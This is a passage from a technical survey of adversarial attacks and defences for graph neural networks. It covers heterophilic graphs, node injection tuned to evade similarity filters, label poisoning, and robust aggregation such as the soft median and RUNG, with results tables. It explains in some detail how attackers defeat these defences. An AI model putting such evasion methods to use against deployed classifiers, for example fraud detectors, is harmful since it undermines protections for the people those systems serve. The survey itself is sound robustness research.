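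One part of the benchmark comes closer to an adaptive test. Ngo and colleagues ran PR-BCD, the memory-saving variant of PGD, both with a fixed surrogate and in a version optimised against the defended model, and found only marginal differences. This could mean that the defences they tested have few weaknesses of their own, or that the adaptive version was weak. Mujkanovic and colleagues warn that applying PGD directly to a defence may produce a poor attack unless the attacker also deals with thresholds, unstable gradients and the choice of loss. A weak attack seems the more likely explanation, at least for GNNGuard, since tailored attacks cut its score by more than 60%.

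*Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (2025) also found that earlier work had underrated GNNGuard, which performed surprisingly well on graphs whose nodes carry text when advanced text encoders turned that text into features. Better features could help even against an attacker who knows the defence. If papers on different topics rarely look alike, the attacker has fewer harmful edges that pass as similar. With the word counts of Cora-ML, two papers may look alike because they share a few common words. Testing whether this advantage is large enough to matter would require an attack that optimises against GNNGuard and the encoder's features together.

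## When do similar features and clusters mislead the defence?

Mujkanovic and colleagues tested the similarity defences under fairly favourable conditions. Their attacks changed only edges, the training labels were correct, and both graphs were homophilic, so genuine neighbours mostly resembled each other. If any of these conditions does not hold, a defence can fail even against an attacker who knows little about it.

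### Graphs where neighbours differ

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, worked out when an attacker gains by joining nodes of different classes. (This is not the group that developed NSPGNN.)

The analysis uses an idealised graph with $c$ classes. Every node's features indicate its class, with the same amount of noise. A share $h$ of each node's neighbours belong to its class, and the rest are divided evenly among the other classes. The classifier is a two-layer GCN without non-linear activations, and the attacker changes one edge after training.

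On a homophilic graph, the attack loss then increases only if the attacker adds a link to another class or removes a link within the class. On a heterophilic graph, the answer also depends on the target's number of links, $d$, and on that of the node at the other end, $d_a$. Adding a link within the class harms the target only if $d > c-2$,

$$d_a \ge \frac{(d+2)(c-1)}{d-c+2},$$

and $h$ is low enough. With five classes and a target with ten links, the other node needs at least seven. If it has 20, $h$ must be below 0.084.

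A simple count makes the first condition plausible. Suppose a node's $d$ neighbours are spread evenly over the $c-1$ classes other than its own. In the plain mean over the node and its neighbours, its own class has weight $1/(d+1)$ and each other class has weight $d/((d+1)(c-1))$, so its own class has the largest weight if $d$ is at most $c-2$. After averaging, a node with few links still looks like its own class, while a node with many links looks like its neighbours' classes.

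Zhu and colleagues tested the theory by using Nettack to change one edge per target on five real graphs. FB100 is a Facebook network with two classes, and Snap is a sample of a patent network with five classes. The table compares how often genuine edges and Nettack's edges join nodes of the same class.

| Graph | Genuine edges within a class | Nettack's edges within a class |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 80.4% | 0% |
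| PubMed | 80.2% | 0% |
| CiteSeer | 73.6% | 0% |
| FB100 | 53.1% | 50.0% |
| Snap | 13.4% | 35.3% |

A defender who knew every node's class could pick out the false edges quite well on the citation graphs. The same knowledge would be almost useless on FB100 and misleading on Snap, where false edges joined nodes of the same class more often than genuine edges did. These percentages come from only 112 successful attacks on FB100 and 51 on Snap, but they are very far from those for the citation graphs.

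Nettack added these edges because it relies on the GCN's predictions, which are often wrong on these two graphs. It always connected nodes that the GCN placed in different classes. The exception in the theorem does not explain these edges, since Nettack almost always used nodes with only one or two links.

Similarly, Zhu and Ai observed that attacks on the heterophilic graph Squirrel increased the share of edges within a class. This can happen even when most false edges join different classes, as in Snap, because the genuine edges do so even more often.

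### What happens to the defences on such graphs

Zhu and colleagues also tested GNNGuard and Pro-GNN. Nettack poisoned 60 randomly chosen targets at a time, changing as many edges for each target as that target had. The table gives the percentage of targets classified correctly before and after the attack.

| Graph | GCN | Pro-GNN | GNNGuard | No edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.8 → 18.3 | 79.4 → 48.9 | 77.2 → 58.3 | 64.4 |
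| CiteSeer | 72.8 → 20.6 | 67.2 → 32.8 | 67.8 → 59.4 | 70.6 |
| FB100 | 56.1 → 0.0 | 51.1 → 33.9 | 67.2 → 0.6 | 57.8 |
| Snap | 30.6 → 2.2 | 27.2 → 17.8 | 28.3 → 9.4 | 30.0 |

GNNGuard was the best of these models on clean FB100, beating the GCN by 11 points, but it got almost every target wrong once the attack added false edges. Its clean result shows that it was not deleting useful genuine edges, which is the usual worry about filters on heterophilic graphs.

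Besides heterophily, the density of FB100 may be another reason. Its nodes have 77 links on average, so the attacker could add dozens of edges to a typical target. When Metattack instead spread its changes over the whole graph, with a budget of 20% of the edges, GNNGuard's accuracy on FB100 fell only from 65.7% to 60.9%, still above the 56.6% of a model that doesn't use edges.

The results on Snap are weak evidence for or against defences. No model in the study reached 31% there, and the one that used no edges did about as well as the best, so the edges barely help even when they are genuine.

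Zhu and colleagues propose giving the node's own representation a separate weight from its neighbours'. In its simplest form, a layer computes

$$\big((1-\alpha)\bar A+\alpha I\big)XW,$$

where $\bar A$ takes the plain mean over the neighbours and $\alpha$ is the weight on the node itself. In the small example with two real and four false neighbours, the neighbours' mean is −0.33. With $\alpha=0.5$ the total is +0.33, whereas the plain mean over all seven nodes was −0.14. This does not require the node to resemble its neighbours, although the proof that it limits the damage covers only graphs with more homophily than chance.

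Several models use such a design, with mixed success. Under Nettack on FB100, CPGNN classified 49.4% of targets correctly and GraphSAGE 33.9%, but GPR-GNN only 2.8%. Adding a low-rank approximation to GraphSAGE raised its accuracy to 60.0%, slightly above that of the model without edges. However, adaptive attacks exploited the same approximation in SVD-GCN.

The joint-cluster loss looks promising on heterophilic graphs, but only because nobody has tested it against attacks there. Miao and colleagues report that it improved SGC as well as a GCN, raising SGC's accuracy from 63.9% to 71.9% on Chameleon and from 53.8% to 62.0% on Squirrel. They attribute this to using the whole cluster as a reference instead of the direct neighbours. On Wisconsin, SGC gained only 0.3 points and reached 52.2%, while a plain network trained on the features alone reached 81.0%.

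These graphs were all clean, and the four graphs that Miao and colleagues attacked were all homophilic. METIS groups linked nodes, but linked nodes in a heterophilic graph need not share a class. It is hard to predict what false edges would do to such clusters. Zhu and Ai have already run Metattack on Chameleon, so testing this would not require a new attack.

### Injected nodes that resemble their targets

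In an injection attack, the attacker adds new nodes, chooses their features and links them to existing nodes. In a citation graph, for example, anyone can write a new paper, but changing an existing paper's citations may be difficult. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) compares injection attacks with attacks that change existing edges.

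An optimal injection attack harms an undefended linear GCN at least as much as an optimal attack that adds false edges. For every false edge between $u$ and $v$, the injecting attacker can instead add a node $w$ linked to both, with features that change the prediction for $u$ by the same amount. The attacker can then adjust the features of $w$ to do more damage.

But that adjustment makes $w$ easier to detect. Chen and colleagues show that each optimisation step lowers the similarity between $w$ and its target or leaves it unchanged. They also prove that a filter that deletes every edge at or below the lowest similarity among genuine edges can make injection less harmful than adding edges. The proof assumes an ideal case in which the features reveal the class perfectly, but in the experiments injection attacks did almost no damage to similarity defences on Cora and CiteSeer.

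The attacker can avoid this problem by rewarding similarity. Chen and colleagues measure how well a node fits in by the cosine similarity between its features and the weighted sum of its neighbours' features,

$$h_u=\mathrm{sim}\Big(x_u,\;\sum_{j\in\mathcal N(u)}\frac{x_j}{\sqrt{d_jd_u}}\Big),$$

and subtract the average over the injected nodes from the loss that the attacker minimises:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{attack}}-\lambda\,\frac{1}{|V_{\text{inj}}|}\sum_{u\in V_{\text{inj}}}h_u.$$

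Suppose one set of features gives an attack loss of −2.0 with a similarity of −0.5, and another gives −1.5 with a similarity of 0.6. The first does more damage to an undefended model. With $\lambda=1$, subtracting the similarity from the loss gives totals of −1.5 and −2.1, so the attacker picks the second, which has the lower total.

The next table shows the effect of ATDGIA, one of their attacks, which uses a rule of thumb to find vulnerable nodes. The three middle columns give the percentage accuracy of whichever similarity defence did best, and the last column gives the accuracy of a model that ignores edges.

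| Graph | No attack | Injection | Injection with similarity reward | No edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 85.7 | 83.1 | 42.2 | 61.8 |
| CiteSeer | 74.9 | 74.7 | 61.1 | 65.6 |
| Computers | 93.2 | 86.0 | 80.9 | 84.1 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 70.8 | 67.0 | 45.6 | 52.5 |

With the reward, even the best similarity defence did worse than a model that ignored the graph. The other four attacks had similar results on Cora, where accuracy was 83–84% without the reward and 47–57% with it. In attacks on selected nodes, the largest drop was on Reddit, from 92.4% to 46.8%.

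Chen and colleagues computed all of these attacks on an ordinary GCN, without access to the defence. In Mujkanovic and colleagues' tests, GNNGuard held up well against evasion attacks made for other models. But Chen and colleagues' attacks defeated this kind of defence with only a general guess that the defender compares features.

The GNNGuard paper tested its defence against an attack that was rewarded for linking similar nodes. The attack did not defeat the defence, probably because it could only link existing nodes and had to find pairs that were both similar and harmful to link. An attacker who can inject nodes can create one that meets both conditions.

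As $\lambda$ increases, the attack does less damage to an undefended GCN. But averaged over all the models tested, adding the reward lowered accuracy in nearly every comparison, usually by a few points. An attacker who does not know whether there is a filter therefore has reason to include the reward.

No one seems to have tested the joint-cluster loss against node injection. Injected nodes have no training labels, so they cannot contribute directly to a cluster's label or average. They could still change the average by attaching to labelled nodes, or change the clusters by adding links to the graph that METIS partitions.

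### Word counts and text embeddings

Chen and colleagues worked with continuous features, which an attacker can adjust in tiny steps, but a paper's word vector in the original Cora contains only zeros and ones. *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (2025) reports that the similarity reward is less effective on such discrete features, probably because it relies on the gradients of a surrogate model. The same paper presents an attack that keeps similarity close to normal for both kinds of features, although the comparison uses two graphs and one random seed.

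When a graph's nodes carry text, language models can turn that text into continuous vectors. GNNGuard did well with such embeddings in *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning*, but an attacker can still write a new paper that resembles the target paper.

With text, though, the attacker also has to write something that produces the embedding they want. Chen and colleagues let the attacker choose any vector whose entries stay within the range of the data, and there may be no readable text with that embedding. Their results therefore probably overstate the danger for a defender who computes the embeddings from the text. A fair test would have the attacker write the text, then embed it with the same language model as the other nodes' text.

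### Fake features that attract real links

Features can also be false without any injected nodes. *Training Robust Graph Neural Networks by Modeling Noise Dependencies* (Yoon et al., 2025) gives the example of Bob, who fills his social media profile with false interests. Alice and Tom follow him because of them. A system that assigns people to communities then uses these links and puts Alice and Tom in the wrong one, so the false profile has corrupted edges and labels as well as features.

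Misleading edges that exist because the nodes' profiles look alike are about the worst case for a similarity filter. Jaccard-GCN would keep these edges, and GNNGuard would give them a high weight.

In and colleagues respond with DA-GNN, which tries to infer the clean graph and clean labels behind the observed data. It learns a strength $\hat p_{ij}$ for every candidate link and trains these strengths to reproduce the observed edges. Before comparing a strength with the observed edge, it mixes in the similarity $s$ of the two nodes' features:

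$$\hat p^{\,\text{reg}}_{ij}=\theta\,\hat p_{ij}+(1-\theta)\,s(x_i,x_j).$$

For an edge in the graph, the target is a number between 0.9 and 1. Suppose the target is 1, $\theta=0.5$ and the edge's current strength is 0.5. If the two nodes' features have similarity 0.9, the mixture is 0.7, which is 0.3 below the target. If the similarity is 0.1, the mixture is 0.3, which is 0.7 below. Training therefore pushes up the edge's strength more than twice as hard when the nodes are dissimilar. If similar profiles already explain why two people are linked, the link counts less as evidence of a real relationship. Pro-GNN's smoothness term does the opposite and favours links between similar nodes.

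DA-GNN still relies partly on similarity. It favours links between nodes with similar surroundings, and another term in its loss encourages linked nodes to have the same predicted class. That term could be harmful on a heterophilic graph.

When In and colleagues simulated this kind of noise on several graphs, DA-GNN reached 69.7% accuracy on Cora at the highest noise level, 50%. Pro-GNN came second of eleven models with 66.4%, so relying on features did less harm there than the example of Bob suggests. On Photo, a graph of products, the gap was much larger, with DA-GNN at 87.6% and Pro-GNN at 48.9%.

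DA-GNN was also tested on two graphs built from Amazon reviews to imitate fake reviews in online shops. In node classification, it scored 61.4% on the first graph, against 62.0% for SG-GSR, a rival that assumes the labels are correct. Both scored 80.2% on the second. The claim that DA-GNN consistently outperforms the alternatives is therefore too strong.

An ablation does not establish that the link from features to edges is essential. On Cora at the 50% level, removing the link from a slightly simplified version of the model lowered accuracy from 68.7% to 56.1%. But the change also stopped the model from using features to infer the graph and from using the graph to infer the classes, and either could account for much of the drop.

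The noise in these experiments follows a fixed procedure and does not target the model's weak points. A real attacker could design profiles to attract the most harmful links, and accuracy would probably be lower.

### False labels in a cluster

Training labels can also be wrong, by accident or because an attacker flipped them. With ordinary cross-entropy, each false label trains the model towards the wrong class for one node. The joint-cluster loss uses each label twice, once for the node itself and once in computing the cluster label.

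Take the earlier cluster with one labelled paper of class 1 and four of class 2. If an attacker changes one of the four to class 1, the cluster label goes from (0.2, 0.8) to (0.4, 0.6). The targets for that paper and for the three remaining papers of class 2 are then

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.4&0.6\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0.4&0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

The entire target of the paper with the flipped label is in the wrong row, so the cluster does not protect it. The other three papers keep their correct row, and the false label changes only what the model has to predict about their cluster.

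A false label probably has little effect on other nodes when clusters are large. On Cora with five clusters, each has about 28 labelled papers, so one false label moves the cluster label by less than four percentage points. But an attacker who can flip 5% of the 140 labels could choose all seven from the same cluster and change a quarter of its labels. With more clusters, each would have fewer labels, so each false label would have a larger effect. These are only calculations, as Miao and colleagues did not test the loss with poisoned labels.

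A defender can also use the graph to look for suspicious labels. Bissessur, Bal and Muehlebach (2026), in *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning*, do this with a method called CoLAT. It repeats four steps during training:

1. Update the classifier on the current labels.
2. Update a second network, the detector, which learns similar representations for linked nodes with the same label and dissimilar ones for linked nodes with different labels.
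3. Score each labelled node by how badly it and its neighbours fit that pattern, and select the $k$ nodes with the worst scores.
4. Give each selected node the label, other than its current one, that increases the classifier's loss most.

The last step is a form of adversarial training, meant to make the model depend less on any individual label. Sometimes it also happens to restore a correct label.

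Bissessur and colleagues tested CoLAT against two existing attacks, NTK and SMulti. The table gives the percentage accuracy of an ordinary GCN and of CoLAT when the attacker flipped 10% or 30% of the training labels.

| Graph | NTK, 10% | NTK, 30% | SMulti, 10% | SMulti, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 64.7 → 77.7 | 46.3 → 53.4 | 66.7 → 78.8 | 35.6 → 67.4 |
| CiteSeer | 67.2 → 72.9 | 33.2 → 42.9 | 67.4 → 71.4 | 41.0 → 59.4 |
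| PubMed | 69.4 → 77.1 | 35.2 → 76.4 | 74.3 → 78.4 | 49.9 → 71.1 |

CoLAT also beat four methods for noisy or poisoned labels in most settings. The clearest exception was CiteSeer with 20% of labels flipped by SMulti, where a method called PIGNN reached 69.8% and CoLAT 62.0%.

Bissessur and colleagues partly credit CoLAT's improvement in accuracy to corrected labels, but their own count makes this doubtful. In one run on Cora-ML, the SMulti attack flipped 28 labels. CoLAT restored ten of them but flipped 13 correct ones, so the number of wrong labels rose to 31. Accuracy still increased by 12 points. Either the new errors were much less harmful than the attacker's, or most of the benefit came from training on labels that keep changing.

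Another experiment supports the second explanation. With 20% of labels flipped by SMulti, using the detector once to change suspicious labels before training gained about 8 points, compared with about 25 for the full method. The gain also depends on the detector. When the selection used the classifier's own loss instead, the gain against SMulti with 30% of labels flipped fell from about 31 points to 5.

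CoLAT depends on homophily, because it treats a label as suspicious when it disagrees with the neighbours' labels. On Actor, a heterophilic graph, it lowered clean accuracy from 29.4% to 27.8% and did not help against NTK, though it gained about 4 points against SMulti. The method also assumes that the edges are genuine. An attacker could add false edges between a flipped node and others with the same false label, which would make the label look normal. None of these attacks was designed to evade the detector.

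### When the correct answer changes

All of these tests count a prediction as correct if it matches the node's class before the attack. That makes sense if the new edges are forged. But graphs also change for ordinary reasons, and new edges can be good evidence that a node's class differs from what its features suggest.

Suppose there are two classes, and each neighbour of a paper independently shares its class with probability 0.8, about the level in Cora. Each neighbour from class A then multiplies the odds for class A by 4, and each neighbour from class B divides them by 4. If the paper's words favour class A by 9 to 1 and it has two neighbours from class A, the odds are 144 to 1. Adding four links to class B papers changes the odds to 9 to 16, a 36% probability of class A. If those four links are genuine, they are enough to change the best prediction to class B.

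The degree-plus-two budget of Zügner and colleagues allows exactly four changes for this paper. In general, using the whole budget to add links to class B makes class B the better answer unless the words favour class A by more than 16 to 1. Some attacks reported as successful may therefore have changed the graph so much that a perfect classifier would also have changed its prediction.

A model that keeps its old answer in such a case is too robust. Gosch and colleagues raised this problem in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) and call it over-robustness.

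Similarity defences seem especially prone to discounting real links that carry useful evidence. Suppose a criminal takes over a bank account and starts sending money to other fraudulent accounts. The owner's profile stays the same, so the new links are the main evidence that something is wrong. But a similarity filter would discount them because they connect accounts that look nothing alike. A defence that relies on the account's old cluster could discount them too.

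The graph alone may not show whether someone forged the links or the account really sent the money, so a classifier cannot always be right in both cases. A defender has to decide which is more likely. Forged links should be rare among transactions that a bank records itself, so ignoring unusual transactions could be more dangerous than trusting them. Fake followers on a social network are much easier to create than fake bank transactions.

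The usual robustness scores always reward a model for ignoring new edges, so they do not penalise over-robustness. Synthetic graphs allow a better test because the rule that generates them also determines the best answer after each change. The test would then penalise a defence both for changing its prediction too early and for failing to change it when it should.

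## How do robust aggregation and adversarial training compare?

Similarity and cluster defences depend on evidence that the attacker hasn't changed, such as a paper's words or the community around it. Robust aggregation uses only a node's neighbours. In each layer, it replaces the weighted mean with a statistic that a few unusual neighbours can't move far. Adversarial training can keep the mean and instead change the model's weights by attacking the model during training.

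### One outlier among four neighbours

Suppose a node's four neighbours have the values 1, 1, 1 and −10. Their mean is −1.75, so one neighbour has outweighed the other three. The median is 1. If the attacker finds a neighbour with the value −100 instead of −10, the mean drops to −24.25 but the median is still 1.

Statisticians describe this difference with the breakdown point, the smallest share of the values that someone has to change to move the result arbitrarily far. For an estimator $t$ and $n$ values $X$, it is

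$$\epsilon^*(t,X)=\min_{1\le m\le n}\Big\{\frac{m}{n}:\ \sup_{\tilde X_m}\lVert t(X)-t(\tilde X_m)\rVert=\infty\Big\},$$

where $\tilde X_m$ is any version of the data with up to $m$ values changed. One value is enough to move the mean, so its breakdown point is $1/n$. The median's is $\lfloor (n+1)/2\rfloor/n$, or about one half.

An attacker on a graph usually adds values instead of replacing them. A node with $d$ genuine neighbours has $d+1$ genuine inputs, including its own, so the attacker needs at least $d+1$ false neighbours to move the median arbitrarily far. A typical CiteSeer paper has three links, so it could withstand three false ones. Zügner and colleagues gave Nettack a budget of the node's degree plus two, which is always enough to add the $d+1$ false neighbours needed.

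The breakdown point also assumes that false values can be as extreme as the attacker likes, but a false neighbour is an existing node with ordinary features. In the earlier example, a node and its two real neighbours have score +1 and every false neighbour has score −1. The mean and the median both turn negative at the fourth false neighbour, so using the median doesn't raise the number of edges needed to flip the sign. With two false neighbours, the median is still 1 while the mean has dropped to 0.2, which may matter in the next layer. The median helps most if attackers choose neighbours with extreme values.

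False neighbours seem to stand apart from genuine ones at least some of the time. In *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020) plotted the inputs to a GNN's last layer for one node under attack by Nettack. The false neighbours formed a tight group away from the genuine ones. When they made up only about 25% of the inputs, the weighted mean lay outside the region that the genuine inputs spanned.

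### The soft medoid

A GNN can't simply use the median. Its inputs are vectors, and training needs useful gradients for all of them. Geisler and colleagues started from the medoid, which is the input with the smallest total distance to all the others, and replaced the hard choice of one input with a weighted mean:

$$t_{\mathrm{SM}}(X)=\sum_{i}s_i x_i,\qquad s_i=\frac{\exp\big(-\tfrac1T\sum_j\lVert x_j-x_i\rVert\big)}{\sum_q\exp\big(-\tfrac1T\sum_j\lVert x_j-x_q\rVert\big)}.$$

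An input with a large total distance to the others gets a small weight. The temperature $T$ controls how strongly distance reduces the weight. The result approaches the medoid as $T$ approaches 0 and the ordinary mean as $T$ grows.

For the values 1, 1, 1 and −10, each 1 has a total distance of 11 to the other values, and the outlier has 33. With $T=10$, the outlier's weight is about a ninth of that of each 1, and the result is 0.61 instead of the unweighted mean of −1.75. The outlier's weight falls as it moves farther away. At −100, the totals are 101 and 303, and its weight is so close to zero that the result is 1.00.

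The same reasoning gives the guarantee. If all genuine inputs lie at one point and all false ones at another point a distance $p$ away, then

$$\frac{s_{\text{false}}}{s_{\text{genuine}}}=\exp\Big(-\frac{(n_{\text{genuine}}-n_{\text{false}})\,p}{T}\Big).$$

As long as genuine inputs are in the majority, the outlier's weight shrinks exponentially with $p$ while its value grows only in proportion to $p$, so its contribution tends to zero. More generally, Geisler and colleagues prove that the soft medoid has a breakdown point of about one half at any finite temperature, which is the best possible.

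The soft medoid protects much less against outliers that are close to the other inputs. For the values 1, 1, 1 and −1, the soft medoid with temperature $T=10$ is 0.63, and the mean is 0.5. A lower temperature filters these outliers more strongly but also discards more of the genuine inputs.

In a GNN, edges already have weights $a_i$, so the soft medoid measures weighted distances, multiplies each $s_i$ by $a_i$ and rescales the result to keep the total weight the same. The guarantee holds if the false inputs have less total weight than the genuine ones. This condition is hard to meet for papers with two or three citations, so Geisler and colleagues combined the soft medoid with graph diffusion convolution (GDC), which adds weighted links to nearby nodes. A paper with few citations then has many inputs, which makes the unusual ones easier to identify.

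They tested the result with certificates, which guarantee that no change within a given budget alters a prediction. An attack shows only that certain changes do harm. Their method, randomised smoothing, classifies many randomly altered copies of the graph and takes a vote. The margin of the vote determines how many edge changes the prediction can withstand. The guarantee is probabilistic and applies to the vote, not to a single run of the model.

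The table gives results on Cora-ML. The middle columns show how many added or deleted edges the vote certifiably withstands, averaged over the nodes it classifies correctly.

| Model | Added edges | Deleted edges | Accuracy without smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.25 | 5.37 | 82.3% |
| Jaccard-GCN | 0.02 | 5.43 | 77.5% |
| GDC | 0.25 | 5.25 | 83.5% |
| GDC with medoid | 0.73 | 6.28 | 72.4% |
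| GDC with soft medoid, $T=1$ | 0.66 | 5.70 | 82.3% |
| GDC with soft medoid, $T=0.2$ | 0.89 | 6.31 | 77.0% |

Diffusion alone doesn't help against added edges, but adding the soft medoid raises the certified number from 0.25 to between 0.66 and 0.89. The soft medoid's milder setting is as accurate as the GCN, and the stronger one is five points less accurate. Jaccard-GCN did worse than the GCN against added edges, though certificates are lower bounds, so Jaccard-GCN's true robustness could be higher.

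The improvement is about threefold by the summary score that Geisler and colleagues use, but the guarantee for a typical node is small, and even the best average guarantee covers less than one added edge. They also found that models with more protection against edge changes had less protection against feature changes.

The soft medoid compares every pair of inputs, which makes it slow. On Cora-ML a training epoch took 41 milliseconds instead of 5, and with diffusion it took 211 instead of 7. To limit computation, the method uses only the neighbours with the largest weights, up to 64 per node on Cora-ML.

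### The soft median and graphs with millions of nodes

Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, found a cheaper substitute. Their soft median first computes the median $\bar x$ of each dimension separately, then weights every input by its distance to that point:

$$t_{\mathrm{SMed}}(X)=\sum_i s_i x_i,\qquad s_i\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{\lVert\bar x-x_i\rVert}{T\sqrt d}\Big),$$

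where $d$ is here the number of dimensions. In the example with one outlier at −10, the median is 1, and $T=5$ gives the same result of 0.61 as the soft medoid did with $T=10$. The cost grows in proportion to the number of neighbours instead of its square, and the breakdown point is still about one half.

Combining the soft median with graph diffusion gives Soft-Median-GDC, the version that later studies test. To handle larger graphs, Geisler and colleagues also added the soft median to PPRGo, a GNN that collects information from important nearby nodes in a single step instead of layer by layer.

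Testing at this scale also required a new attack. On the study's largest graph, which has 111 million papers, PGD would need about 49 petabytes to store its numbers for all pairs of nodes. Geisler and colleagues therefore developed PR-BCD, the memory-saving variant, which works on one random block of pairs at a time. It keeps those that seem promising, replaces the rest with new random ones and repeats. PR-BCD and PPRGo together fit on a graphics card with 11 GB of memory.

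On Cora-ML, PR-BCD changed up to 10% of the edges after training. These were transfer attacks, computed on an ordinary GCN.

| Model | No attack | PR-BCD, transferred |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.7% | 64.5% |
| Jaccard-GCN | 81.8% | 66.7% |
| SVD-GCN | 78.1% | 72.4% |
| GDC | 84.2% | 67.4% |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 82.4% | 75.2% |
| PPRGo | 82.6% | 70.0% |
| PPRGo with soft median | 82.1% | 77.0% |

PPRGo with the soft median beat the GCN by 12.5 points, of which 5.5 came from the change of architecture and 7 from the soft median. With diffusion, the soft median added 7.8 points. SVD-GCN also did well in this test, but adaptive attacks later broke it, so these results are weak evidence of robustness to an attacker who knows the defence.

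The results on very large graphs are more striking. On the graph of 111 million papers, attacks on single nodes succeeded on around 90% of targets with plain PPRGo and about 30% with the soft median, when the attacker could change a number of edges equal to a quarter of the target's links. On a graph of 2.4 million products, with a budget of half the target's links, the soft median reduced the success rate from 90% to 1%. PR-BCD can use PPRGo's own gradients here, which makes it a harder test than a transfer attack. However, the budgets stay well below the number of false neighbours at which the median breaks down, so a robust aggregator ought to do well under these conditions.

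Geisler and colleagues warn that a high breakdown point doesn't prove adversarial robustness and that their defence could give a false sense of security.

### Soft-Median-GDC against adaptive attacks

Geisler and colleagues attacked their own defence, Soft-Median-GDC, directly, which few other teams did with theirs. Mujkanovic and colleagues then built stronger attacks that lowered its estimated robustness further. Soft-Median-GDC still had some advantage over the GCN in some settings, most clearly against evasion attacks on Cora-ML, but the gains were smaller than Geisler and colleagues had reported.

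The researchers had to adjust the attack in three ways. After diffusion, the defence keeps only the 64 largest weights for each node. The discarded weights have no gradient, so the researchers switched this step off while searching for edges. They also computed each node's distance to the median for all other nodes, not just its neighbours, because otherwise most candidate edges would have no gradient. They then started the search from graphs from successful attacks on other models. For poisoning, a graph made for Pro-GNN worked as a starting point, but one made for the GCN was a poor choice.

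Deleting edges was unusually effective against Soft-Median-GDC, as it was against GNNGuard. For Soft-Median-GDC, the median may be the reason. When a GNN takes the mean, one extreme false neighbour can outweigh several genuine ones, so adding edges helps an attacker much more than deleting them. With a median, a false neighbour counts only once, however extreme it is, so deleting a genuine neighbour shifts the balance just as much as adding a false one.

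This is still better than the similarity defences, which ended up no better than the GCN. Robust aggregation judges a neighbour by comparing it with the other neighbours, rather than by a fixed rule that certain edges always pass. The attacker therefore has to outnumber the genuine neighbours or stay close to them.

### RUNG and the bias that builds up

In *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*, Hou, Feng and colleagues (2023) ran their own adaptive evasion attacks on single nodes of Cora-ML and CiteSeer. Of the defended models, only the soft median, TWIRLS and ElasticGNN were clearly more robust than the GCN. These three performed almost the same, and all of them did worse than a model that doesn't use edges as the attack budget grew.

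Hou and colleagues explain both observations by rewriting the models as solutions to one kind of problem. Each looks for node representations $f_i$ that stay close to their starting values $f_i^{(0)}$ and vary little along edges:

$$\min_F\ \sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal E}\rho(y_{ij})+\lambda\sum_i\lVert f_i-f_i^{(0)}\rVert^2,\qquad y_{ij}=\Big\lVert\frac{f_i}{\sqrt{d_i}}-\frac{f_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\Big\rVert.$$

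The models differ mainly in the penalty $\rho$. A GCN corresponds to $\rho(y)=y^2$, which leads to means. The three robust models use $\rho(y)=y$, either exactly or approximately, which leads to medians.

The slope of the penalty is the force with which an edge pulls its two nodes together. With $y^2$ the force is $2y$, so the most dissimilar neighbour pulls hardest. With $y$ the force is 1 at any distance, so an outlier pulls no harder than any other neighbour, but the pulls of many false edges still add up.

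The effect appears in a median as soon as the genuine values are spread out, for example, when false neighbours at −20 are added to five genuine ones with values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4.

| False neighbours | Mean | Median | With RUNG's penalty, $\gamma=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | −1.67 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 2 | −4.29 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | −6.25 | 0.5 | 2 |

The median never comes close to −20, but each false neighbour moves it another half step in the same direction, a systematic shift that statisticians call bias.

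RUNG, the model that Hou and colleagues propose, uses a penalty that levels off, known as the minimax concave penalty:

$$\rho_\gamma(y)=\begin{cases}y-\dfrac{y^2}{2\gamma}&\text{if } y<\gamma,\\[2mm]\dfrac{\gamma}{2}&\text{if } y\ge\gamma.\end{cases}$$

The penalty's slope is $1-y/\gamma$ up to the threshold $\gamma$ and zero beyond it. A similar neighbour therefore pulls with nearly full force, and the pull weakens as the difference grows until it reaches zero. The last column of the table shows the single value that minimises the sum of these penalties, without the term for the starting point. This value stays at 2.

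This protection also has a limit. A fourth false neighbour raises the total penalty at 2 to 25.5, above the penalty of 25 at −20, so the best solution jumps to the false group. The median would have moved only to 0. RUNG's second term makes such a jump less likely by keeping a node near its starting value.

The new penalty is harder to minimise because it isn't convex. RUNG solves a sequence of simpler problems with squared penalties, in which each edge has the weight

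$$W_{ij}=\frac{1}{2y_{ij}}-\frac{1}{2\gamma}\quad\text{for } y_{ij}<\gamma,\qquad W_{ij}=0\ \text{otherwise}.$$

Each step serves as one layer of the network. It takes a weighted mean of the neighbours' values and the node's starting value, then recomputes the weights. Ordinary gradient descent would need a carefully chosen step size, since large steps diverge and small ones are slow. Hou and colleagues avoid this by approximating the curvature of the problem with a diagonal matrix, which sets the size of each step.

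Written this way, RUNG looks a lot like a similarity defence. It gives an edge less weight as the two nodes' representations move apart and removes it once their distance exceeds a threshold $\gamma$, much as GNNGuard does. But GNNGuard weights each neighbour relative to the others, so a false neighbour gains influence when the attacker deletes the genuine ones. RUNG's weights depend on the distance itself, so a neighbour beyond $\gamma$ stays excluded however few others there are.

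Hou and colleagues report that RUNG is significantly more robust than earlier models and keeps its accuracy on clean graphs. An attacker who knows the threshold $\gamma$ would look for false neighbours just similar enough to influence a node. The threshold also blocks gradients, as Jaccard-GCN's does, so the reliability of RUNG's robustness results depends partly on how well the attacks worked around this.

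### Training with a guarantee against feature changes

Robust aggregation and similarity defences both concern false edges. *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) deals with false features, which the similarity defences mostly assume are absent. The attacker may change up to $Q$ words in the neighbourhood that affects a prediction, and at most 1% of the vocabulary in any one paper in the graph. The attacker makes these changes after training and cannot change the edges.

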